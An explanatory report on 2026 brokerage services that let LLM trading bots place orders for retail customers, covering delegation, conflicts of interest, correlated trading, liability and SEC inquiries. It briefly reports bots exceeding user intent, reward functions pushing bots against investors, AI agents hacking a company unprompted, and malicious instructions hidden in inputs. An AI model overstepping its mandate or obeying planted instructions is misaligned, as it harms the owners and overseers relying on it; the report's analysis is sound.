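# Delegating investment decisions to autonomous bots: trust, accountability and the risks of shared strategies

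## What an investing bot is and what its owner hands over

An investing bot is software that chooses and places trades for someone without that person deciding each one. Banks and hedge funds have run trading programs for decades, and since about 2008 savers have had robo-advisers, services that use a questionnaire and fixed rules to allocate a customer's money. In spring 2026, several brokers began letting ordinary customers connect an AI system to a brokerage account, tell it in everyday language what they want, and leave it to trade with real money.

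The brokers call these systems agents. Most are LLM bots, which make decisions using a large language model, a system that is trained on text and reads instructions and news in plain language. A bot's owner is the person whose money it invests. Its mandate is everything the owner has told it to do and not to do, including any limits in the account settings.

People disagree about whether letting bots invest people's money is a good idea. Some hold that adults may hand their savings to a bot at their own risk, just as they may buy a lottery ticket. Others think the firms that build, host and earn money from the bots should be responsible for the results. A separate worry is that many bots running on the same few models may all sell the same shares at the same time, which could affect people who don't own a bot. Knowing how a bot turns its owner's instruction into a trade helps in judging these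 views.

### One trade, step by step

Suppose an owner keeps $10,000 in an account for her bot and gives it a sample instruction from Interactive Brokers, a large online broker: "Each morning, trim any position above 10% of my portfolio back to 8%." Overnight, her shares in a chip maker rise to $1,200, or 12% of the account.

The broker supplies the account, and the owner decides how much money to put in it. When Robinhood (2026), a US broker popular with small investors, opened its platform to bots on 27 May, it gave each bot a dedicated account and barred it from spending money held elsewhere. Interactive Brokers does much the same with its AI Partition, a separate part of the client's main account. However, a bot on Robinhood can read data across all of the owner's accounts there, according to Finder, a product comparison site that lists this among the service's drawbacks.

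The mandate has a soft part, the text that the model reads and interprets, and a hard part made up of hard limits. These are caps that software outside the model enforces and the model cannot change. Robinhood's customers can cap how much a bot trades at a time, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

The soft part can be read in at least three ways. If "portfolio" means everything in the bot's account, including cash, the bot should sell $400 of the chip shares. If it means only the money invested in shares, the total shrinks with the sale, and the bot has to sell about $435 to reach 8%. If the owner has another $90,000 at the same broker and meant to include it, the position is 1.2% of her portfolio and the bot should sell nothing. A programmer writing this rule in code would have had to choose one meaning, but the owner's wording leaves the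 choice to the model, which may choose differently from one morning to the next.

The model comes from an AI company. In the demonstration that Roberts watched, the customer chose between two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The company can stop the bot by suspending the service or retiring the model, and it has no particular reason to time this to suit the owner. Once running, the model works in a loop. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the steps. The model takes in market information, draws on a store of past experience, reasons its way to a decision and places the order, and the outcome feeds into the next round. For the chip shares, that means fetching the positions, working out the 12%, perhaps looking for news, and deciding on an amount.

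An investing bot gets prices and news through data feeds. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced that its own in-app bots would come with dozens of market data sources, plus paid extras from 11 companies. The extras include a Nasdaq measure of investor sentiment for $10 a month and a tool that detects stocks spreading on social media for $8. A supplier can cut off its feed or get a figure wrong, and the bot may then trade on the wrong figure.

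The model connects to the broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes as an open standard for connecting AI agents to external apps and services. The broker publishes a set of tools, such as "read positions" or "place order", and the model calls them with short structured messages. Setting this up takes little skill. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, for example, tells owners who use the Grok chatbot to paste one web link into Grok's settings. The connection is also the easiest place to stop the bot. The owner can disconnect it with a tap, and the broker, which runs the server at the other end, can refuse its requests.

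Then the bot sends its order to sell $400 of shares. The broker checks it and passes it on, often to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell all day and pays the broker for customers' orders. The Information reports some uncertainty about whether bots' orders are worth more or less to market makers than people's orders. They could be worth less if bots react faster to news, or more if bots' strategies are easy to anticipate. Until someone fills the order, the owner or the broker can cancel it, and the exchange can halt trading in the share. For a widely traded share, they may have well under a second to do so. After that, the owner can only reverse the sale by buying the shares back at the current price.

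Last, Robinhood notifies the owner on her phone of every trade. It also keeps a running record of the bot's activity, and its support staff can compare what she asked for with what the bot did. This helps her prevent the next trade, but unless she has asked to approve orders, she learns of a sale only after it has happened. Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", and under its terms, the customer bears the losses.

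### Suggesting, asking and acting alone

How much an owner hands over depends on who makes the final decision. When an owner delegates least, the bot only suggests investments. With Interactive Brokers' screener, for example, a client types "small-cap tech stocks with strong cash flow", receives a ranked list and does the rest herself. Around the time of Robinhood's May launch, OpenAI's ChatGPT could analyse a user's finances but could not trade, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

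At the next level, the software prepares an order and the owner approves it. An earlier Robinhood assistant, available only to paying members, filled in the order form and left the customer to check the price and quantity and submit the order. With Interactive Brokers' older AI tool, the client's chatbot drafts instructions, which stay in a separate tab until the client submits them.

At the fullest degree of delegation, the bot trades without asking its owner. Strictly speaking, only this makes it an investing bot, since an owner who approves each order still decides each trade. But the difference can be small. Robinhood's in-app bots ask for approval by default, and the owner can turn that off at any time. Approval doesn't always involve much of a decision either, because the bot has already chosen which trades to show the owner and which to leave out, and someone who approves fifteen trades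 in quick succession is probably not weighing each one.

It also matters whether the approval step is an instruction to the bot or a setting on the platform. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help text for customers who bring an outside bot, warns that if they have asked it to act without approval, it can place trades without their confirmation. That wording suggests that, for outside bots, "ask me first" is just another instruction in the mandate, and works only as well as the model follows it. For the in-app bots, Robinhood describes approval as a setting among its safety controls, which should be more reliable.

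### What is different from older automation

A robo-adviser uses a questionnaire to collect a customer's age, income and tolerance for losses, converts the answers into a risk score, and buys the mix of funds that its rules assign to that score. Customers who give the same answers get the same mix. When rising share prices move the mix away from its target, the service sells some of the funds that have risen and buys those that have lagged. The customer provides only the questionnaire answers, not instructions such as "sell my shares if the war spreads".

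The fixed-rule algorithms of professional traders can be far faster and more intricate, but they are closed in the same way. A rule might be to sell 50,000 shares in small slices over an afternoon, or to buy whenever a price falls a set distance below its recent average. The people who wrote the rule can read it line by line and test it on ten years of past prices. Given the same input, it does the same thing. Professionals also use machine-learning models, which are harder to read. Xia and colleagues describe conventional models of this type as black boxes that predict a price or a return without an explicit chain of reasoning.

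An LLM bot can take an open-ended instruction and respond to events that nobody listed in advance. In one example, from a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times, an owner tells a bot to watch the president's social media posts for market signals. Nobody could write a fixed rule for every such post. But as the chip shares showed, this flexibility also means that the owner cannot know in advance what the bot will do, and running it once on past data does not establish that it would do the same again.

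Some products sit in between. The owner describes a strategy in words, a model turns the description into fixed rules, and an ordinary program then carries them out. The owner can inspect the rules before any money moves, but the bot can't react to events the rules don't cover.

### The products of 2026 and how many people use them

Finder's article on a congressional inquiry into these services dates the start of the wave to 31 March, when the broker Public began to roll out its Agents. Others followed within weeks. Robinhood's service began with shares only and had added options and crypto by the autumn. Two large brokers have joined since the start of October. Interactive Brokers announced fully autonomous trading on 21 October, across more than 75,000 listed stocks, options and funds. Charles Schwab, a much bigger firm whose clients hold $13.33 trillion, has taken a far more limited step.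 *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server to Connect Clients' AI Platforms* (2026) describes a pilot in which selected clients can prepare and place trades through Anthropic's Claude, with the client "in-the-loop".

| Firm | Date (2026) | What it lets a bot do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 31 March | Trade after the customer has approved the bot itself | Finder |
| Moomoo | April | Trade for customers of the platform | Hindustan Times |
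| Robinhood, outside bots | 27 May | Trade from a dedicated account, with or without approval | Robinhood |
| Coinbase | 11 June | Trade crypto within the user's limits on trade size and spending | Finder |
| SoFi (Composer) | Late June | Run rules that the customer sets and can first test on past prices | Finder |
| Robinhood, own bots | 29 September (announced) | Trade from inside the app, with approval on by default | Robinhood |
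| Interactive Brokers | 21 October | Submit orders without approval of each one | Interactive Brokers |
| Charles Schwab | Autumn (pilot) | Prepare and place trades with the client involved | Charles Schwab |

The best figures on use come from Robinhood, which has an interest in making them sound large. By 29 September, more than 150,000 of its customers had opened a bot account. A month later, its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that these accounts held over $250 million and that use was accelerating (Chinese transcript in 金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). He added that the accounts start empty, so customers chose to move all of this money in.

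Bot accounts are a tiny part of Robinhood's business. Robinhood (2026) reported 28.9 million funded customers and $383 billion in assets at the end of October. About one customer in 200 had opened a bot account, and the bots held roughly 65 cents of every $1,000 on the platform. The average bot account held less than $1,700, which suggests that people are trying the bots out rather than handing over their savings.

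Robinhood announced in September that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts reported this as bots "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but using a tool includes looking up a price or checking a balance. Thirty million uses is about 200 per account per day, which is plausible for software that keeps checking the market but absurdly high for trades in accounts of this size.

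Bots' share of trading volume is harder to estimate, because a small account can trade a lot. If Robinhood's bots sold and rebought everything they held once a day, they would trade about $500 million, around 3% of the $14.8 billion in shares that Robinhood's customers traded on an average day in October. The real share is presumably well below that. Moomoo's US chief executive, Neil McDonald, estimated that bots could execute some 20% of his platform's volume by the end of 2026. He is selling the product, but Moomoo's customers may also differ from Robinhood's, so a year-end figure would be useful.

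These services are months old, and nearly everything researchers have learned about how LLM bots behave comes from laboratory studies and simulations. To be useful in practice, those findings would have to hold for the accounts described here.

### Why the bot may not want what the owner wants

Economists call the trouble that comes with delegating the principal-agent problem. A principal (here the owner) hands a task to an agent who knows more about it than she does and who may be pursuing something else. Either condition alone is manageable, because it hardly matters that she cannot check the work of an agent who shares her aims, and she would quickly notice a difference in aims if she could see everything the agent did. The harm comes when both are present, as when a stockbroker trades a client's account too often because each trade earns him a commission and the client cannot tell a good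 trade from a pointless one.

Owners see little of what their bots do. By Robinhood's figures, the average bot uses the broker's tools 200 times a day, while its owner sees a few notifications.

The difference in aims is less obvious, since a bot draws no commission, but training is one source of it. Developers train a model to raise a score, set by a reward function, and that score can fail to reflect what the owner cares about. A bot trained to earn the highest return over a month may learn to put everything into one volatile share, because the return is very high in the months when the share rises. FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, raised this risk in its 2026 oversight report. According to The Decoder's summary, poorly tuned reward functions could push bots toward decisions that hurt investors or markets. FINRA also warned that bots might go beyond what a user intended.

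The firms around the bot also have their own aims. Robinhood earns money when market makers pay for its customers' orders, so it gains from a bot that trades often. Model suppliers charge by the amount of text a model processes. Data companies sell subscriptions, and a single $10-a-month feed costs a $1,700 account about 7% a year, more than many investors hope to earn after inflation. Even if none of these firms cheats, the owner is the only party whose sole interest is the account's balance.

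The usual ways to control human agents are to tie their pay to results, watch them, and limit what they may do. Pay doesn't motivate a bot. The owner can watch it, but that takes the attention she was trying to save. That leaves limits, which is why the brokers' safety features consist largely of separate accounts and spending caps. If the bot can only buy shares with the cash in its account, the most it can lose is the deposit. If it can borrow money or trade some kinds of options, it can lose more.

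### Three ways for bots to move together

An owner can protect herself fairly well against one bad bot, but much less well against the danger of a thousand other people's bots trading alongside hers. Discussions of that danger tend to conflate different things.

Herding means setting aside one's own information to follow what others have done. Suppose a bot analyzes a carmaker's accounts and concludes that the shares are overpriced. It then detects a surge of buying, infers that the buyers have information it lacks, and buys. If the next bot does the same, both end up holding shares that neither would have bought alone. The Wall Street Journal's report describes a 19-year-old investor, Dean Ahrens, whose bot searches for big, aggressive options trades that probably come from institutions and then follows them. His bot follows others by design, but it has no contrary view to set aside.

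Correlated decisions are alike because the bots share a model, data or prompts, even though none copies another. Suppose a thousand owners each ask the same model at 9 a.m. what to do about a company's earnings report, and the model misreads a one-off tax gain as growth. All thousand bots buy, though none has seen another's order. Finder's account of the lawmakers' letter to the US securities regulator uses "herding" for bots that were trained on similar data and independently converge on the same trades, but these are correlated decisions. The distinction matters because hiding other investors' trades from the bots would weaken herding, in which investors copy one another, but would not prevent the shared misreading.

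Crowding means that many investors hold the same positions, however they came to hold them, so that one's sales hurt the others. Imagine 50 bots that all own a small company's shares. One owner needs cash for a new roof, so her bot sells, though nothing about the company has changed. The sale pushes the price down 4%. Ten of the other bots have mandates that require them to sell after a 4% loss, so they sell too. There are few buyers, and the price drops again. This has also happened to professionals. In the "quant meltdown" of 2007, a number of funds that traded by computer model rushed to sell at the same time and took large losses.

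## The case for letting people delegate at their own risk

Bot accounts are probably still too small to disturb the market as a whole, so for now a bot that trades badly mostly hurts its owner. Supporters of the new services argue that if the owner bears the loss, she should decide whether to delegate. She may also have good reasons to delegate, since a bot gives her tools that only institutions used to have, keeps to a plan when she might panic, and stops when she tells it to. The loudest advocates run the brokers that sell the service, but some economists also favour automated advice, more cautiously and with better evidence.

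### Access to institutions' tools

Vlad Tenev worked with automated trading before he ran the broker Robinhood. According to Entrepreneur's *Robinhood CEO Predicts That AI Agents Will Catch Up to Human Traders*, he told CNBC that he wants to give the everyday person "the same tools, the same computation, the same power" that high-frequency trading firms have had for decades. Their computers place orders within tiny fractions of a second. In Entrepreneur's *Robinhood CEO Says ‘Everyone’ Should Use This Method to Work*, he says that bots can also trade around the clock and in several kinds of asset at once. Neil McDonald of Moomoo says in the Hindustan Times report that his customers are "becoming mini hedge funds".

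Automating a strategy used to require programming skills, but now it takes a few sentences. The same report describes Colin Edsman, a hairstylist and stay-at-home father who runs several Claude bots from a laptop on his kitchen table. One scans the market for promising shares, another checks his positions before the close, and a third writes a weekly report.

Economists make the more modest argument that software widens access to advice because it can serve small accounts cheaply. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, point out that human advisers cost too much for many small investors and may pass on their own biases. At the end of 2017, the robo-adviser Betterment managed about $12 billion for 306,000 customers, an average of roughly $39,000 each.

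But having a hedge fund's tools is different from having its advantage. A fund beats other investors when it knows something they don't or acts before they do. A data feed that any Robinhood customer can buy gives subscribers little information that thousands of others don't also have. Their bots are also too slow to act first. An LLM bot may spend several seconds reasoning about a trade, and the market maker that fills its order may be one of the high-frequency firms Tenev has in mind.

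Institutions can also spread research costs over far more money, whereas a single paid data feed can use up much of a small bot account's return. Running the models costs money too, although Robinhood is offering one cheaper model free until the end of the year. Its executives told Roberts that the cost of most transactions would be negligible, but he notes that heavy research could change that.

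The economists' version of the argument is stronger, but it mostly supports robo-advisers. Someone who wants a cheap, diversified portfolio can already get one without an LLM bot.

### Discipline

Investors who have tried bots often praise the bots' lack of emotion. Angel Gutierrez, a full-time options trader, built a bot that scores his contracts to decide when to sell, and calls it "a software version of me with no emotions".

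Investors make predictable mistakes when they trade by hand. One is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have gained and keep those that have lost. Suppose someone holds ten shares that are up and ten that are down. If she sells two of the winners and one of the losers, she has realised 20% of her gains and 10% of her losses, a gap of ten percentage points. An investor who ignored purchase prices would show no such gap on average.

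The main field evidence that automation helps comes from D'Acunto and colleagues, who studied customers of an Indian broker. In July 2015, the broker introduced a free tool, the Portfolio Optimizer, which about 12,700 customers had used by early 2017. The tool started with the shares a customer already held and could add up to 15 heavily traded ones. It used three years of daily prices to estimate how each share moved and how the shares moved together, then looked for the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio. This ratio is the expected return above a safe interest rate divided by volatility, the size of the portfolio's swings. Diversification reduces volatility because the shares' swings partly cancel out. If two shares each have a volatility of 30% a year and move independently, an even split between them has a volatility of about 21%. The customer saw the proposed portfolio and could place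 all the trades with one click.

D'Acunto and colleagues first compared the same customers before and after they used the tool. Those who had held only one or two stocks roughly doubled that number, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns relative to the market. Across all users, annual volatility, measured relative to the market's, fell by about two percentage points.

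Customers who already held more than ten stocks gained much less. They traded more and paid more in fees, but earned no better returns. The median user held 11 stocks, so about half of users were in this group. Users were also richer than other customers, with an average of 1.1 million rupees at the broker against 434,000. This weakens the argument from access, because the people who stood to gain most were not the typical users.

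The results on biases were more even, and these are what the discipline argument needs:

| Bias | What the customer does | Change after using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition effect | Sells winners more readily than losers | Gap fell by about 30%, from 2 percentage points to 1.4 |
| Trend chasing | Buys shares that have just risen | Fell by about 1%, from a level that showed no clear bias on average |
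| Rank effect | Sells the best and worst performers and ignores the middle | Sales of the best performers fell by about a quarter; no clear change for the worst |

A before-and-after comparison can mislead, however. A customer who has just decided to put her finances in order might try the optimizer and also start selling her losing investments, which she might have sold without it. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore used the broker's phone records from days when its human advisers rang customers to promote the optimizer. They compared customers who answered and used it during the call with customers who missed a call on the same day. They subtracted one group's change after the call from the other's, which removes anything that affected both groups alike.

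All three biases again fell more among customers who used the tool, and those with fewer than five stocks again added more. But the fall in volatility disappeared. The comparison also isn't quite a randomised trial, because the first group includes only people who agreed to try the tool, who may differ from those who would have answered and declined. The journal version, by D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), still reports lower volatility and better returns for investors who had been poorly diversified, and some fall in volatility for the rest. The evidence that the tool reduced biases therefore looks stronger than the evidence that it made portfolios safer.

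It's a good study of a simple tool, but there are several reasons to doubt that its results carry over to LLM bots. The optimizer didn't use the price the customer had paid for a share, so its proposed trades could not reflect any reluctance to take a loss. This alone might explain the smaller disposition effect. D'Acunto and colleagues also consider that customers may have learned better habits, but their data cover too short a period to test this.

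An LLM bot has no such protection. As The Decoder notes, a bot connected to Robinhood can read the account's order history, and its owner can tell it to do almost anything with that information. An owner could tell the bot never to sell at a loss, and it might follow that rule more strictly than the owner would. Dean Ahrens's bot, which follows big options trades, arguably automates trend chasing.

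AI models may not diversify well either when they choose the investments. The Hindustan Times report describes a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which researchers asked AI models for a general investment strategy. The models recommended concentrated portfolios of highly valued companies that often appeared in the news, which is nearly the opposite of what the optimizer did for customers with one or two stocks.

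The Indian customers also made the final decision themselves, and the median user ran the optimizer only once. The study therefore covers something like a single portfolio adjustment, which is very different from months of unattended trading.

The discipline argument is partly right. An owner who decides on a calm day when she will sell, and has software carry that out, is less likely to act on panic later. Laboratory experiments also suggest that LLM bots follow the crowd less than people do. But a fixed rule protects her from panic more reliably than a model that reinterprets her wishes every morning. Gutierrez's description of his bot points to another limit, since a software version of a trader with a bad strategy will carry out that strategy without emotion.

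### Control

In its May announcement, Robinhood wrote that autonomous trading "doesn't mean surrendering control over your finances". The owner sets the budget, gets a notification of each trade and can disconnect the bot with a tap. Tenev told CNBC that people would ultimately still be "calling the shots".

Control also makes automated advice more attractive. D'Acunto and colleagues cite research by the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output, even slightly. If automation helps poorly diversified savers, the option to change its output is valuable if it makes them willing to try it, even if they rarely use that option.

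As long as the bot can't borrow or trade options, the budget is the strongest of these controls, because it caps the owner's losses even when she isn't watching. The Information reported this summer that Robinhood's customers were largely using bot accounts to experiment, and that some appeared to use them mainly for research. These customers can probably afford the losses they are risking.

The other controls work only if she is paying attention. But Robinhood is about to add Loops, standing instructions that a bot carries out repeatedly around the clock, and suggests running one overnight to look for opportunities "while you sleep". In its May disclosures, Robinhood made customers responsible for monitoring their positions and ensuring that the bot operates as intended, and said it does not supervise or audit the outside bots that customers connect.

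Even an attentive owner may not understand what her bot is doing. FINRA has warned that bots could act without human approval and make decisions that are hard to follow, according to The Decoder. She can learn from a notification that the bot has sold 14 shares, but she also needs to know whether the sale was a mistake.

Keeping control over a bot can also make it harder for an investor to stay disciplined. Semafor's *Robinhood allows users to use AI agents to trade stocks* raises the worry that everyday investors are prone to panic when markets dip, and a bot doesn't remove that danger if its owner can overrule it. Suppose the market drops 8% and the bot, following its mandate, buys more of the falling shares. Its owner gets an alert for each purchase, and by lunchtime she has disconnected the bot and sold everything, as she might have done without it. D'Acunto and colleagues make a similar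 point about robo-advisers, noting that full control leaves room for failures of self-control and for trading too much.

An investor can't have both full control over her bot and full protection from her own rash decisions. A broker could improve the trade-off by letting her stop the bot immediately but making her wait a day before giving it a new mandate. She could still stop it in an emergency, but it would be harder to rewrite the plan in a panic.

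### Freedom

The argument from freedom doesn't depend on bots being good investors. In the Hindustan Times report, Irene Aldridge, a former quantitative trader who now researches AI and financial markets, calls the technology "a real breakthrough" for individuals and adds, "Do this at your own risk." Adults may already buy volatile shares on a whim, so it seems odd to forbid them to have software place the same orders with the same money.

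People are often bad at trading by hand, too, so a bot doesn't have to be brilliant to improve on their results. At the Indian broker, customers who never used the optimizer bought shares that trailed the market by an average of 3.6% over the next three months, and sold shares that trailed it by about 2.5%. On average, they would have done better to keep what they had, even before fees.

How much this helps the case depends on what the bot replaces. A mediocre bot could leave an owner better off if she would otherwise pick shares herself, but worse off if she would otherwise have left the money in an index fund, which holds the whole market. Robinhood could help show which is more common by publishing where the money in its bot accounts came from.

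Trading by hand takes time, which protects people who trade badly by limiting how often they do it. A bot also removes that limit. Someone with a job and children may manage three bad trades a week, but her bot could make 30 a day. The Indian customers paid about 15% more in trading fees after they started using the optimizer, even though that tool only made trading easier.

To take a risk freely, a person must also have some idea of its size. A lottery publishes its odds, but nobody can tell an owner the odds for her particular mandate on a model released a few months ago. Bug's *Robinhood otvorio API za AI agente* reports that most results in one early live trial were losses. Today's owners may be enthusiasts who understand this, but Edsman hopes that bots will become easy enough for his 57-year-old mother to earn some extra money in retirement. The argument from freedom is weaker for someone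 who depends on her savings and has heard mainly from people whose bots did well. It also covers only the owner's own losses, not the risks she imposes on other investors.

Roberts reports Robinhood's version of the argument, which is that hosting bots does not amount to financial advice and that a customer who follows a bot's suggestion is in much the same position as one who asks the internet or a friend. Unlike most friends, however, Robinhood earns money when the customer trades. Transactions brought in $867 million of its $1.42 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump*. Bug reports that Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, an investor-protection group, said trading more often raises Robinhood's fee income but doesn't benefit the typical small investor. TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on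 AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) quotes a Morgan Stanley analyst who expects the expanding platform to bring "more activity/customer and greater monetization of that activity".

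## The case that the firms behind a bot should answer for it

An owner who accepts the risk of using a bot controls only part of that risk, contrary to a premise of the argument from freedom. She sets the budget and writes the instructions, but other people train the model, design the broker's tools and decide which checks an order must pass. Their employers earn money when the bot runs. Critics of the brokers' current terms think these firms should pay for at least some of the losses. Finder's *What happens to your money* compared five platforms' disclosures and found that all of them place the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

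The critics have some support in Congress. On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ask who is responsible for what bots do. They warn against letting brokers use the technology to evade their responsibilities, though they don't say who should pay.

Someone other than the bot has to answer for the harm it causes. A bot owns nothing, so it can't compensate anyone, and it has no savings or career to lose, so the threat of a fine doesn't make it more careful. Fraud law is also hard to apply to a bot because it usually requires scienter, meaning that someone intended to deceive or knew they were deceiving. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company this summer without human instruction, the securities lawyer Joseph Hall asked what could replace scienter when no person is behind a financial crime, in *Hugging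 Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*.

This argument rules out holding the bot responsible, but it doesn't establish whether the owner or the firms should answer for the loss. To show that the firms should, supporters need a reason to think the firms are better placed than the owner to bear it.

### Who can prevent a loss most cheaply

On 22 February, a bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent everything it held, about $250,000 by its own account. Finder reports that an OpenAI employee had built it days earlier and told it to "make no mistakes". The bot wasn't connected to a broker, but a broker's bot could misjudge an order in the same way. A hard limit on the size of a transfer would have stopped the payment, and a programmer could have added one quickly.

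Legal economists often argue that, to reduce accidents, the law should place a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, an idea developed by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Suppose that one bot in a thousand misplaces a decimal point each year and costs its owner $1,000. Across 150,000 accounts, roughly the number at Robinhood, the losses come to $150,000 a year. If the broker can build a check for $20,000 that catches these orders, it should. Owners could also catch them by reviewing every order, but even at one minute a week each, that would take 130,000 hours a year.

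If the broker's terms make the owners bear the loss, however, the broker saves no money by building the check. It might still build one to protect its reputation, and several brokers do offer limits on trade size. But customers who have never heard of decimal errors are unlikely to choose a broker because it protects against them.

The same reasoning sometimes places responsibility on someone other than the broker. An owner who tells her bot to put everything into one biotech share can avoid that loss more easily than anyone else. If a model tends to misread earnings reports, its developer is best placed to fix the problem because it can test the model on thousands of reports. The argument therefore supports dividing responsibility by type of error rather than making one firm pay for everything.

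### What an owner can learn about her bot

One reason to expect more of the firms is that owners can't easily tell a good bot from a bad one. Foster and Sherman write that the models' output can be unpredictable and hard to reproduce or audit, and that their training data may favour certain companies or investment products. A model may also lack basic facts about the owner, such as how soon she will need the money.

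She can't learn much from her results either. Suppose her bot trails the market by an average of 3 percentage points a year, which is a lot, but luck moves its result in any one year by about 15 points in either direction. After *T* years, the uncertainty in her estimate of the average (its standard error) is 15/√*T* points. To be fairly confident that the bot is bad and not just unlucky, she needs the shortfall to be at least twice that uncertainty, which takes 100 years.

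A firm that sees many accounts can find out how well its bot performs much sooner than a single customer can. If the accounts' results were independent, 100 of them would give the firm as much evidence in one year as one customer would get in a century. Bots that share a model tend to have good and bad years together, so the firm would need more accounts than that, but it would still know long before its customers did. As long as customers bear the losses, the firm has little reason to check and even less reason to tell them what it finds.

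### What the broker gains

A broker's stake in frequent trading could also influence how its software guides customers. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, described the general problem in the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*. Software that guides investors has an optimisation function, a formula for the result it is designed to maximise. If that formula includes the firm's revenue as well as the investor's return, the software may reduce one to increase the other.

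Suppose an app can suggest one of two trades. The first should earn the customer $10 and the broker $0.20, while the second should earn her $9.50 and the broker $2. Software that counts only her gain suggests the first, but software that also counts the broker's revenue compares $10.20 with $11.50 and suggests the second. She loses 50 cents and will never notice, but if the app does this to a million customers, they lose $500,000 in total.

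The worry that a broker will encourage too much trading applies most directly to its own bots, because it chooses the models and can shape their instructions. When a customer connects an outside bot, the broker doesn't set the model's goals, but it still decides which tools and limits to offer. A broker that earns money from orders has little reason to suggest a cap on daily trades. Those earnings are a motive, but they aren't evidence that any broker has tuned a bot to trade too much. An outside auditor could look for such evidence by giving the same mandate to a broker's bot and to an outside bot on the same model, then comparing how often they trade.

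### Thirteen questions for the SEC

Foster and Sherman asked the SEC to answer 13 questions in writing by 31 July. Their letter carries seven names, although *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) lists an eighth signatory, Brittany Pettersen.

| Theme | Questions | What the lawmakers asked |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 1, 2 | Did the SEC consult brokers and AI companies, and did it give any of them approval, an exemption or guidance? |
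| Safeguards | 3, 5 | Does it require or recommend measures such as order-size limits, trade approval, transaction logs and a process for customers' disputes? |
| Responsibility | 4, 6, 7, 8 | What liability do AI developers bear? Does a third-party bot reduce the broker's duties? When must a bot or its developer register, and must it act in the user's best interest? |
| Fitness of the models | 9, 12 | Can the models comply with securities law? Might they act on invented facts, rumours or malicious instructions hidden in what they read? |
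| Customers' data | 10 | Which rules govern what AI developers do with information about an investor? |
| The wider market | 11 | Could bots with similar training or aims increase volatility or manipulate prices? |
| The SEC's powers | 13 | Does existing law suffice, or must Congress act? |

Question 6 is whether using someone else's bot changes what the broker owes its customer. Robinhood classifies outside bots as third-party tools. If that label reduces a broker's duties, brokers could offer much the same service with less responsibility by leaving the model to another company. Questions 4 and 7 concern that other company. Foster and Sherman note that AI developers have so far worked "largely outside the securities regulatory framework", so a customer with a complaint might find that neither firm owes her much.

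No reply from the SEC had become public by early December. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on elmerdata.ai (2026), a personal blog written with some AI help, explains that the letter is a request the SEC can ignore, that its signatories belong to the minority party, and that agencies often answer such letters late, privately or never.

In May, before the letter, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy", though the SEC will not tell them which models to use. That makes responsibility fairly clear when a broker builds and runs a bot itself. But as elmerdata.ai points out, it's unclear who has deployed a bot when the broker provides the account, another company supplies the model and the customer connects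 the two.

The SEC has not settled that question since. On 23 October it published its priorities for inspecting firms in 2027, which National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* summarises. Inspectors will check whether firms' algorithms give advice that fits investors' profiles. This is a useful test of a broker's own advisory software, but it may not cover a bot that the customer brings.

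New rules don't seem close. In October, the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" (Jarvis, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*, 2026). On 3 December, SEC Chair Atkins named the trading of securities on blockchains as his top priority (The Block, *SEC Chair Atkins signals broader tokenized securities rulemaking in coming months*, 2026).

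### The rule that the SEC withdrew

The lawmakers also urged the SEC to revisit a rule it had proposed in 2023 and later dropped. The proposal grew out of the GameStop episode of early 2021, when small investors, many using phone apps, helped drive up the share price of a struggling video-game retailer. SEC staff studied the episode and recommended four areas for action, including how apps encourage people to trade. The SEC voted three to two, along party lines, to propose the rule on 26 July 2023, according to ICI, the fund industry's trade association.

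The rule would have applied to brokers and investment advisers that use predictive software in their dealings with investors. According to Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI*, a firm would have had to look for conflicts of interest before using such software and periodically afterwards. If it found one that put its own interest ahead of investors', it would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effects. The firm would also have needed written policies and records.

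Under the SEC's proposed rules, a firm would not have been able to deal with a conflict of interest just by telling customers about it. The SEC thought the necessary disclosures could be so long, technical and changeable that investors would struggle to understand them, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes Rules on Broker-Dealer and Investment Adviser Use of Predictive Data* (2023).

The proposal covered the design of the app as well as advice. Gensler gave the example of his own dislike of green. An app that detected this could show him prompts in another colour, and he asked whether that would be for his benefit or its operator's. Better Markets (2023) argued that younger investors' familiarity with technology makes them susceptible to such nudges.

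Two commissioners opposed the proposal. In *Statement on the Proposals re*, Uyeda (2023) objected that it was too broad. It covered any method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes", which the SEC itself said included a spreadsheet with financial calculations. He thought it might even cover a pocket calculator, and that firms would waste hours documenting why their calculators had no conflicts of interest. In his view, existing rules already dealt with conflicts in brokers' recommendations, and any new rule should have covered only what they missed.

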